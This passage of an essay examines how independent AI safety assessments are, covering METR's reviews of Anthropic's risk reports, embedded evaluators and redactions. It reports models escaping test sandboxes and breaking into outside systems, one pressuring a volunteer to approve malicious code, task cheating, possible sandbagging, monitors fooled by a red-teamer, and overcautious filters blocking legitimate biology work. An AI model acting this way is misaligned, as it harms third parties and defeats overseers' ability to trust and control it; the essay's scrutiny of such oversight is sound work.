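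Under the new system, the researchers assigned the auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other technicians repeated the measurements at some of the plants. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate. The plants in the comparison group stayed under the old system.

Under the old system, auditors reported a suspicious number of readings just below the legal limit. When technicians repeated the measurements, they found that about 29% of the audit readings had wrongly passed a plant that was over the limit. The new system cut these false passes by about 80%, to roughly 6% of readings. The plants also polluted less, by about 0.21 standard deviations, or a fifth of the typical variation between plants. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from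 more honest people taking the job.

The experiment changed who chose the auditor, who paid, how often anyone checked the audits and, later, how much auditors were rewarded for accuracy, so it can't show how much difference changing the payer makes on its own. An AI company that paid its evaluators through a neutral fund, but still picked them and never let anyone repeat their tests, might get little of the benefit.

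Gujarat's auditors also differ from AI evaluators. They competed on price for plants that wanted a pass, and few people outside the regulator read their reports. Evaluators of frontier models are better known and have more reputation to lose. But anyone with the right equipment can measure smoke again, while two experts may disagree about what a bioweapons test shows even when they have the same data. This makes it easier to slant a judgement than a measurement, and harder to prove that someone did.

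US cloud security is a closer comparison because the government already relies on vendor-paid assessors there. To get FedRAMP approval by the traditional route, a cloud company hires a private assessor to test its service and write a report. Officials review the report and decide whether agencies may use the service.

FedRAMP limits this conflict by requiring assessors to be accredited and barring a firm from assessing a service it helped prepare as a consultant. The government also writes the list of security controls, more than 300 for a moderate-risk service, so neither the vendor nor the assessor can simply leave out an awkward one. But the vendor still chooses the assessor, and an assessor that wants to be hired again has a reason to be easy to work with.

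Nobody has tested FedRAMP's assessors with an experiment like the one in Gujarat, so the accuracy of their reports is hard to judge. Even under this imperfect system, a cloud vendor has much less control over its assessment than an AI vendor has over its own safety assessment. An AI vendor usually sets the standard, selects the tests, runs most of them and decides whether the model has passed.

Brundage and colleagues recommend that AI auditors disclose their financial ties, work under standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient reviewer, and observe a waiting period when they move between auditing and industry. They also want urgent work on making auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. Several of the paper's contributors have a conflict of interest too, because they work for organisations that evaluate AI models and could gain from more demand for audits.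 However, the Gujarat results support much of what the paper proposes.

### How far do knowledge and reputation go?

Vendors can reply that nobody else could assess their models as well. Their staff know how they trained a model, which internal versions behaved oddly and where to look for trouble. An outsider may need weeks to learn what an engineer at the company could explain in an hour. This is a strong reason for vendors to run many of the tests, but not for them to set the pass mark or be the only ones who see the results.

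Vendors can also argue that if they called a dangerous model safe, they could lose customers, face lawsuits and attract regulation. This pressure is real for products that millions of people use, because users find faults and talk about them. It is much weaker on a classified network, where the people who see a failure may not be allowed to describe it.

The law also punishes some kinds of dishonesty. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, an agency can debar a company after a conviction or civil judgment for making false statements. The ban usually lasts up to three years and normally covers the whole executive branch. An agency can also suspend a company whose leaders knowingly fail to disclose credible evidence of certain federal crimes connected with a contract, including fraud. Officials are supposed to consider whether the company reported the problem promptly and cooperated. A vendor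 that discovers its staff have lied to an agency therefore has a good reason to report it.

But most biased assessments contain no lies. A company can choose an easy test, describe the result accurately and sincerely believe it is enough. Debarment is also a less credible threat when a supplier is hard to replace, since agency heads may make exceptions to it for compelling reasons. The Pentagon kept using Claude after formally declaring Anthropic a supply chain risk.

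The Gujarat experiment suggests a way to use the vendor's expertise without relying on its good faith. The auditors still took the measurements, but they knew somebody else might repeat them. A vendor could likewise run its own tests, as long as an outsider with no stake in the sale chose some of them and repeated a random sample.

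## How well have the vendors' self-assessments held up?

When outsiders have been able to check a company's safety assessment, they have usually accepted its overall conclusion but found weaknesses in the argument for it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI risks, has more than once agreed with Anthropic that a model was unlikely to cause a catastrophe but found that Anthropic had not provided enough evidence to show it. Most of the known errors made a model or a safeguard look better than it was. Most of the cases involve Anthropic, largely because it publishes long risk reports and has let METR review them.

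### A survey of 16 employees

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic claimed that Claude Opus 4.6 and every less capable Claude posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. The worry is that a model able to do scientists' work could bring dangerous technology, including more powerful AI, faster than anyone can prepare for it. Anthropic used to test for this with sets of research and programming tasks, but Opus 4.6 did so well on most of them that the results were no longer very informative. So the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff.

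The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level Anthropic researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Five people initially gave an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted them and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. It said the five had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection.

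METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found several faults with Anthropic's survey of 16 people. The least alarming answer on the form was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 had privately put the chance at 40%, the survey would have looked unanimous, but a 40% chance is far from "very low". Anthropic followed up only with the people whose answers implied more risk, and it told everyone at the top of the form that the survey was a main input for ruling the threshold in or out. After running its own randomised trials with programmers, METR also doubted that people can judge well how AI affects their work.

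Anthropic had also miscounted. METR learned from Anthropic's correspondence that one of the five never directly said that the model fell short of the threshold. After the follow-up, fifteen people had put the chance below 50% and one had not answered the question.

METR objected to the argument as a whole because Anthropic had ruled out only full automation. Progress could still speed up dangerously if AI ran all the experiments and people only chose the direction. The objection looks good in hindsight, because by October AI was apparently speeding up Anthropic's research a lot without replacing its researchers.

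METR had seen evidence that the public had not, including the survey questions, an internal review of the report, some results of Anthropic's monitoring for faster progress and examples of mistakes Opus 4.6 made. This evidence made the risk look lower, but METR still did not think it was enough to support Anthropic's conclusion. METR agreed with the conclusion because of its own tests of the model and because, after months of public use, there were no credible reports that Opus 4.6 had automated a dangerous field. It would probably have disagreed if it had had only Anthropic's report to go on.

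Anthropic received METR's list of disagreements on March 25 and two versions of the finished review on April 27. In the original, METR judged the report as it stood. In the other, METR assumed that Anthropic would correct the survey result, so it dropped its complaint about how the company had presented the evidence. It still judged the evidence inadequate, because the correction would fix one sentence but not change the method. Neither the report nor the review covered Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model. Amodei has since said that Anthropic first had models of that class in February.

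### "Less than a factor of 2"

In the August report, Anthropic had to say how close it was to its threshold for automated research, which is roughly a doubling of the pace of progress. The report put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2". According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the research was moving twice as fast.

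METR could also read the private version, in which Anthropic was less sure. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and it thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall" (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

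Anthropic's public statement of "less than a factor of 2" was literally accurate, since the factor was 1.97. But in a report about a threshold of 2, readers will probably take that wording to mean a comfortable margin. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR said the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

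METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. Anthropic's assessment was therefore at fault mainly in how it described a borderline case.

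The wording still mattered, because passing the threshold triggers Anthropic's plans for stricter logging and outside review. But the wording is hard to attribute to a wish to avoid scrutiny, since Anthropic had already invited METR in.

METR spent eleven weeks on the broader question of how fast Anthropic's models were improving by October 2026. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on about fifteen staff interviews, data on computing power and headcount, and benchmark scores that include unreleased models. Anthropic combines the scores into a single index, which METR found rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before.

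The philosopher Toby Ord objects that Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually gives a one-time jump in ability. Adjusted for that jump, the scores show progress only about 1.4 times as fast. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez reports that the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that the scores are not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic did not redact. Shlegeris may well be right, but Ord cannot check his claim without the redacted material.

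| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with before October 2025 |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of the index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same data with other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| An analysis that includes all developers' models | 1.4 times |
| Ord's reading, with Mythos as a one-time jump | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement, with the unpublished evidence | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

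The figure may be lower with all developers included because Anthropic had been progressing unusually slowly and then caught up, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration but calls this very uncertain.

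Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its Responsible Scaling Officer, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement, in which he accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check and promises Anthropic's own analysis of its progress.

Five days later, on November 10, Anthropic said in a filing for its share sale that it had met the threshold after all, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The day before, it had said that Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is going.

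In the same filing, Anthropic admitted that it had previously failed to notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. Any assessment based on test results from finished models has this problem, because by the time a benchmark shows a faster trend, the research behind it is over and agencies may already be using the models. METR's correction came 12 weeks after the August report.

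### Anthropic's claims about sabotage

METR's other reviews of Anthropic have followed a similar pattern. The first, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (METR, October 2025), examined Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage. When Anthropic made the same claim about Opus 4.6, METR (2026) agreed, but found several of the supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. METR thought the model might have other undetected bad behaviours. It recommended investigating further whether the model could tell when it was being tested, since a model that can might behave well only during tests.

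METR said it would have been less confident about Opus 4.6 if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without major incidents. This is reasonable evidence, but it comes too late to help anyone decide whether to release a model.

In its August report, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed that section for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They call their review relatively lightweight because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. In a heading in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi summarizes METR's view as questioning the method but affirming that the risk is low.

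### OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI

Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, METR tested whether it, or models soon to follow, might cause a catastrophic loss of control. GPT-5 might have deliberately done badly on the tests, which would have made the results worthless. METR had another AI read GPT-5's written reasoning, found many cases of cheating on tasks, and concluded that the model was probably not hiding its abilities. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) adds that OpenAI's answers to a checklist made METR more confident that its results were not misleading. The result was favourable to OpenAI, but it depended partly on OpenAI's own answers.

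A 2026 check was less favourable. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks inside OpenAI examining the system that monitors the company's own AI agents. Bot Mutiny reports that they found vulnerabilities in the system as it was on and before July 21. OpenAI says it has patched the ones that affected production, but METR has not verified this.

Anthropic's monitoring had similar weaknesses. A METR researcher worked inside the company for weeks, playing a misbehaving AI model, and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But if Anthropic had also monitored the researcher's notes and brainstorming, it would have caught the plan almost immediately. METR therefore thinks current models would find it very hard to do the same (METR, 2026). That judgment depends on models continuing to write out their plans where a monitor can read them.

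METR also ran a pilot assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026, according to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The pilot looked at the risk that AI agents working inside a company might start to operate outside its control. xAI did not take part.

Companies have sometimes released models with no published assessment for outsiders to check. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card, a summary of the model's tests and limits, about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a model card, saying that it was not a frontier model. xAI launched Grok 4 on July 9, 2025 and did not publish a model card until August, so when the Pentagon announced its award to xAI on July 14, the public had no safety document for the company's newest model. A late document may still be accurate, but it is of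 little use to a customer who has already bought the model.

### Models that got out of their tests

In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all disclosed that models had reached systems outside their test environments. OpenAI's case was the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic reported three incidents after reviewing 141,006 test runs.

Three incidents in 141,006 runs is about one in 47,000, so a million runs at that rate would produce about 21. It is also unclear what the 141,006 runs include. U.S. Rep. Casar asked Anthropic about the incidents on August 10. In a follow-up letter, his office complained that the company had not fully answered questions about which period, models and kinds of test it had reviewed, whether these were the only incidents, and how one of its models had tried to obtain money and how close it came to succeeding.

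Anthropic initially wrote to Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals", but later walked this back. The wording comes from a list of complaints by Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, which thezvi reproduces along with Amodei's reply. According to thezvi, Amodei agreed that Anthropic could have handled this better. Misconfiguration and misaligned goals are compatible explanations. A misconfigured test can explain how a model reached someone else's computer, but not why the model attacked it.

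Government testers have had trouble with containment too. During a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 invented identities to pressure a real volunteer who maintained a software project, in an attempt to get malicious code approved. The institute says its investigations have found no evidence of real-world harm, according to Bot Mutiny.

The companies' assessments had anticipated the general danger. Months before the Hugging Face break-in, four companies took part in METR's pilot on agents operating outside a company's control. Anthropic's February report also had a section on models that act against their developers' wishes.

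Anthropic's thresholds don't cover cyberattacks, so its risk reports don't rate them separately. An agent that hacks a stranger's server while working on a test belongs in principle under misalignment, but Anthropic uses that heading to estimate the chance of a catastrophe. Several break-ins that each harm one company can happen without changing that estimate much. An agency would therefore be wrong to read "very low" as a rating of security incidents in general.

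The incidents are more damaging to the claim that test environments contain the models. Anthropic's August report lists sandboxing in training and evaluations among the company's safeguards. A sandbox is a closed-off part of a computer system, meant to keep a program away from everything else. Sandboxes had recently failed at Anthropic and elsewhere, and the report came out four days after the first congressional letter about models getting out. Anthropic did not rely on sandboxes alone, since it also described monitoring and code review.

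The congressman also asked whether anyone inside or outside Anthropic had warned it of the risk. His office says the company has not fully answered this question either. If Anthropic did receive a clear warning, it failed to act on it, which would be worse than having missed the danger.

### Errors that Anthropic found itself

Self-assessment has caught some problems that outsiders would probably have missed. In the best example, Anthropic found and disclosed a gap in its bioweapon filters that had lasted from May 2025 to April 2026, The Next Web reported. METR had not reviewed the weapons sections of the February report, and it would have needed access to Anthropic's internal traffic to notice the gap.

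The same case shows how a self-assessment can be wrong without dishonesty. When Anthropic rated the risk from known weapons as "very low but not negligible" in February, the filters had already been off for nine months in one part of its operations, and the company did not know. In August it changed that rating too. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (rud.is, 2026) calls the change a quiet retroactive downgrade, although the revised rating was still no higher than "low".

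Anthropic has disclosed smaller lapses since 2024. That October, it listed four ways it had fallen short of its own framework in the first year. It had finished one round of tests three days late. It had replaced some of the tasks for testing autonomy without updating the framework. In one area, it had not designed its tests to leave the safety margin mentioned in the framework. Some tests lacked basic techniques for getting a model's best performance, such as letting it try several times and keeping the best answer.

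The last lapse is the most serious, because a model that gets only one attempt can look weaker, and so safer, than it is. Anthropic thought all four lapses posed minimal risk. In two cases, it responded partly by relaxing the rule. It extended the interval between tests from three months to six, and its new policy acknowledged that nobody could yet measure the safety margin with confidence. Both changes may have been sensible, since rushed tests are often poorly done, but readers could judge them only because Anthropic had admitted the lapses.

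thezvi also credits Anthropic with reporting both absolute and marginal risk. It might have looked better if it had published only the marginal figure, which is smaller. In November it announced that it had crossed its research threshold nine days before its shares went on sale, when a company has every reason to sound reassuring. However, it put this in a revised prospectus, where leaving it out could have had legal consequences, and made no separate announcement in its newsroom.

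### What so few cases can show

A company that lets outsiders review its assessments will look worse than an equally careful company that doesn't. If two companies' assessments each contain 20 errors, and only one company admits a reviewer, who finds half of them, that company will have ten published errors and the other will have none. The long list of faults found at Anthropic is therefore not evidence that its assessments are worse than Google's or xAI's, and the published reviews can't be used to rank the companies.

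The direction of the errors can help to distinguish bias from poor tests. Anthropic's survey form, its follow-up messages, the miscount, the phrase "less than a factor of 2", the single-attempt tests and the February rating for known weapons all erred towards reassurance. This pattern is roughly what one would expect from people who want their model to be safe.

But the way these errors came to light may exaggerate the imbalance. METR was looking for reasons why the risk might be higher than Anthropic claimed, and few reviewers spend weeks looking for evidence that a company is too cautious. Amodei gives an example of excessive caution, saying that Anthropic's biological safeguards block so much legitimate work that biologists joke about them and competitors use them as a selling point. If a reviewer audited those refusals as closely as METR audited the survey, the list of errors would look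 less one-sided.

METR's agreement that the risk was low is also weak evidence. It is an informed opinion from people with good access, but it did not test the company's conclusion in the way that a simple check exposed the miscounted survey. No catastrophe has happened, but that would almost certainly be true whether the real chance was one in a thousand or one in a hundred thousand. Outsiders could check companies' narrow claims better than their broad ones, and Anthropic's narrow claims have held up worse.

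### Versions sold to governments

At least one published assessment covers a model sold to a government. Anthropic assessed its main Claude Gov model itself, in its February report. METR's review of the report's section on automated research formally applies to this model too, because the review covers all models less capable than Opus 4.6. But Anthropic's changes for government customers were to the safeguards against misuse, and METR's two reviews of Anthropic's claims that spring dealt with sabotage and automated research, not those safeguards.

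OpenAI, Google and xAI do not appear to have published an assessment of the versions they supply for classified work. Their reports on the commercial models are still useful, since a government version probably has most of the same abilities. But the reports are a poor guide to what the government version will refuse, especially when the contract lets the agency ask for looser filters.

METR's reasoning about Opus 4.6 would also be hard to repeat for a classified model, which has no record of public use to draw on. A reviewer would have to rely more on the vendor's own evidence, which METR found inadequate by itself.

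## How independent are the outside evaluators?

METR takes no money from Anthropic and has publicly contradicted the company more than once. But Anthropic chose to give METR access, decides what it can see, and removed most of the key evidence from METR's biggest public report on the company. The evaluators to whom OpenAI gave access in November 2026 work under tighter limits. No publicly known arrangement lets an evaluator examine how a government agency uses a model.

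An evaluator's independence depends on who selects it, who pays it, what it may see, who controls what it publishes, and whether it can lose access later. An evaluator can be independent in some of these ways but not others. A university laboratory that takes no money from a vendor can still reach the wrong conclusion if the vendor shows it only the flattering tests. A firm with full access may soften a report because it wants to come back next year. In the Gujarat experiment, the researchers took selection and payment away from the polluting plants, which helped a lot. But those auditors could go to a plant and measure the smoke, whereas an AI evaluator often can't measure anything important without the company's cooperation.

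### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, proposes audits that are more demanding than tests of a finished model. The auditor would verify a company's safety claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. The audit would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and wider social harms such as addiction to AI. It would examine the whole company, because a model can do damage before anyone outside has used it.

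The paper grades audits by how much confidence they justify, on a scale of AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

| Level | What the auditor relies on | What the audit can show | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mostly information from the company | Mainly the properties of a particular system | The best current practice, and the proposed baseline for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information and less of the company's word | Risks across the company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
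| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions still, and a wider view of systems and internal processes | The same, with more confidence | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to detect a company that is hiding something | That the company has not seriously deceived the auditor | Not yet feasible |

The auditor may need to see the model's internals, how the company trained the model and divides up its computing power, and records of who decided what. It may also need to interview staff. The auditor needs more of this access at higher levels.

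An auditor checking a company's bioweapon filters at the first level might attack them with hundreds of prompts and accept the company's statement that they run on all traffic. At the second level, the auditor would want records of the traffic. Only a second-level audit would have had much chance of finding the gap at Anthropic, where the filters worked but were off for one group of users for eleven months.

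Brundage and colleagues also say each audit finding should list the conditions under which it holds and expire when those conditions change, because a company can modify a model or the software around it within days of an audit.

### Who chooses and who pays?

Anthropic picked as outside evaluators METR, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, and Faculty, whose parent company Accenture sells services built on Claude. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic was also in talks with Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents had broken into. OpenAI picked Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI also approves the individual members of the research teams. The magazine discloses its own conflict of interest,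 which is that its parent organisation has sued OpenAI.

A company can benefit from choosing its evaluators even if it chooses well, because they can do excellent work on the questions they are given without reaching the one that would embarrass the company. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi considers all four of OpenAI's picks credible. But they specialize in how models behave and what goes on inside them, and OpenAI's first round of assessments concentrates on training and on use by its own staff. Nobody in that round is assigned to check whether customers misuse the models.

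METR is the outside evaluator with the clearest financial independence. Donors fund it, and it accepts no compensation for its evaluations, as KSL notes. In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. AI companies do give it free access and tokens, which it uses for research and engineering as well as for evaluations. This benefit is much smaller than a fee that pays the salaries. If METR lost the free tokens, it could probably raise the money to replace them, but no donor could replace its access to unreleased models.

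### What each evaluator may see

Amodei proposed in September that outside evaluators should work inside AI companies, and Altman promised to give them "employee-like access". The resulting arrangements differ a lot.

| Arrangement | What the evaluator may see | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first tier (SecureBio) | What it needs for a narrow investigation | Anthropic must approve |
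| Anthropic, second tier | More information | The evaluator, subject to redactions it can publicly challenge |
| Anthropic, third tier (six METR staff) | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams see, except customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | METR, subject to narrowly defined redactions it can publicly challenge |
| OpenAI and Apollo (a team of six, for four months) | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and approved staff | Apollo, but OpenAI can ask for redactions and restricts what Apollo may publish from conversations |
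| OpenAI and METR | "Agreed access" for two assessments, of alignment and of monitoring | OpenAI's usual practice is to redact confidential information |
| OpenAI and Transluce | Models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance | The same |
| OpenAI and Goodfire | Models during training | Goodfire will publish findings, but mainly works for OpenAI's researchers |
| Google and Meta, in METR's pilot of early 2026 | Their most capable internal models, including the raw written reasoning, and other non-public information | Each company approved which non-public information METR could disclose |
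| xAI | No comparable arrangement publicly known | |

METR's six staff at Anthropic have company laptops and office space. Anthropic also encourages its employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Such conversations may be more useful than any document, since an employee who mentions in passing that a test keeps crashing can save an outsider weeks of work.

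OpenAI's assessors have less freedom. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's work would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed in October. The company also says that there is no standard yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

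On paper, METR's position at Anthropic goes some way towards the second level of assurance, since the team can look beyond a single model and check statements against internal records. The OpenAI agreements look more like several good first-level audits, each covering one claim or system. Apollo, for example, will examine whether training rewarded models for working against OpenAI's intentions, and whether OpenAI would notice if they did. No arrangement in the table could rule out deception by the company.

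### The fight over publication

When Amodei proposed embedded evaluators, he said they should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed days later that evaluators should have "editorial independence". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that both companies had privately been asking for strict control over the content of evaluators' reports, and were still doing so on October 5, according to two people familiar with the talks.

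The companies feared that evaluators might carry trade secrets to rivals. One source said the companies had discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Reuters also saw a contract under which an evaluator may not publish confidential information without the AI company's consent.

Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and what they published, but that it reserved the right to approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports. It redacts confidential information, and evaluators can say whether it made major redactions.

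These replies leave much of the story unrefuted, even though it relies on anonymous sources. Anthropic confirmed that it wanted a veto over some evaluators, and two days after the report appeared, the company announced the tiers, which include a veto. But one source said the talks with Anthropic had already changed by October 8, before Reuters published anything, so the final terms for METR were not simply a response to bad press.

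A veto over what new evaluators publish is practical because they may not know which details are sensitive, but it also puts them on probation. SecureBio, a nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic will consider giving it more access and publication rights afterwards. This gives SecureBio a reason to be agreeable in its first report, whether or not anyone at Anthropic wants it to be.

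OpenAI's agreement with Apollo restricts publication differently. Apollo may publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer says that her team switched off a monitor for a week to speed up a training run. If Apollo finds the gap in the logs, it can report it. If Apollo can't see the relevant logs and OpenAI declines to confirm the story, Apollo can say only that OpenAI declined and how this limits its conclusions. The rule prevents Apollo from publishing rumors as fact, but it restricts Apollo most where written records are missing.

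### The price of being invited back

Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". The best evidence for this is METR and Redwood Research's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in at OpenAI in the summer of 2026. They had planned two days on site but spent six, over three visits. OpenAI gave them a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps in the data.

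The researchers then changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They said that, apart from the redactions, they removed nothing important to their conclusions, and they stood by their findings. But they said the risk of discouraging companies from inviting evaluators after serious incidents influenced how they wrote, edited and redacted the report.

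This admission is unusually honest, and its reasoning is easy to sympathise with. If a harsh report leads every company to refuse the next investigation, the public may learn less overall. But readers of the report cannot tell which sentences would have been harsher if METR and Redwood had not worried about being invited back. Funding evaluators through donations doesn't solve this problem, because they would still risk losing access.

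More than 200 researchers, including AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, have signed a public letter by evaluators that asks for broad access, independent control of findings and protection from retaliation. Brundage and colleagues would go further and create an "auditor of auditors". This nonprofit would set standards, subject to government approval, and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Evaluators would then have to satisfy both this body and the company they examine about the quality of their work. But this would protect access only if companies could not turn away accredited auditors they disliked.

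### METR's investigation of research at Anthropic

METR's largest published investigation of a single company shows what outside evaluators can learn when they have access, and how little of it may reach the public. METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's progress had sped up, how much of any speed-up came from AI, and whether anything was likely to slow it down.

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on this from August 12 to October 29. They saw benchmark scores, data on headcount and computing power, Anthropic's spending on AI agents, and internal records of how efficient its training methods had become. thezvi quotes METR's account of its access at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The staff interviews had a preset scope that excluded particularly sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic withheld information it considered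 too sensitive. METR also relied heavily on two Anthropic researchers, who it thought knew the most about the subject. They collected data, did some of the analysis and commented on the work.

METR estimated that the pace had roughly doubled, mostly because of AI. It also reported that Anthropic's researchers mainly use AI as an assistant, though there were signs that AI would soon do more on its own. METR saw no evidence of a major obstacle that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it was not confident about this because its view of the possible obstacles had changed several times as it received more detailed information.

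In informal Slack polls, employees reported that Anthropic's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered these answers very weak evidence, because employees gave them with little thought and one person's gain does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

METR then submitted a report of about 100 pages, in which Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. Anthropic did not redact METR's main conclusions, but METR states that the company "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR was able to disclose this and publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, although some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to keep secret.

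METR says that much of the missing evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's are unsure how to combine it. The public therefore has to trust METR's judgement more than METR thinks is ideal. This would be a problem even if METR were fully independent. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected a substantial speed-up before the investigation, so something they saw apparently changed their minds. The same evidence might not persuade another expert, but no other expert outside Anthropic can see it.

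Anthropic's new terms for METR might produce a more informative report next time. The investigation of research speed began before the embedding programme and was separate from it, according to a statement by Anthropic's Sam McCandlish that ETV Bharat reproduces. Anthropic could previously redact anything non-public, but under the new terms it can redact only certain categories of information. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* lists customer data, privileged information and "certain model architecture details" among them. How narrow these categories are will depend partly on whether a chart of training efficiency counts as an architecture detail.

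### Are the redactions justified?

McCandlish says the information was redacted because it is commercially sensitive and because publishing exactly what drives the speed-up "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the danger METR was investigating.

The second reason is better than the usual appeal to trade secrets, which protects only the company, because publishing a detailed method for speeding up AI research could make everyone less safe. The argument is stronger for withholding descriptions of methods than for withholding measurements of the speed-up, which are of little use to a rival. Outsiders can't tell how much of each Anthropic removed without seeing the removed material. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to hide both, two weeks before it sold shares to the public.

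Anthropic did let through some unwelcome findings. On the day METR published its main conclusion, it also stated that Anthropic's August risk report had understated how much progress had accelerated. Any company would dislike that criticism shortly before a share sale, but Anthropic either could not or did not stop it. METR's main conclusion is a poor test of whether Anthropic lets unwelcome findings through, since news of faster progress alarms safety researchers but may please investors.

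The companies' fear of leaks is also reasonable. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, and only the researchers working directly with a non-public model know about it and refer to it by a codename. Even so, METR disclosed two security incidents in August. Attackers had stolen a key that gave access to public models, and they later systematically probed METR's public-facing systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. An evaluator that holds secrets from several AI companies is an attractive target, and it probably can't afford security as good as any of theirs.

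The proposed precautions would have drawbacks. An engineer will say less to an evaluator if a colleague is sitting in. A ban on working for two companies at once would make each evaluator more dependent on the company it was working for, and there are already few qualified evaluators. METR now has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so no such ban applies to it as an organisation, though one could still apply to individual staff.

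Others can still check a confidential report. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the public could get a redacted version of an audit, while the company's board and, in some cases, a regulator read the full text. thezvi wants Congress to obtain METR's full report, by subpoena if necessary. Even one other group of experts with access to all 100 pages could say whether METR's reading of the evidence was reasonable without revealing anything to Anthropic's rivals.

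### Can six people audit a frontier company?

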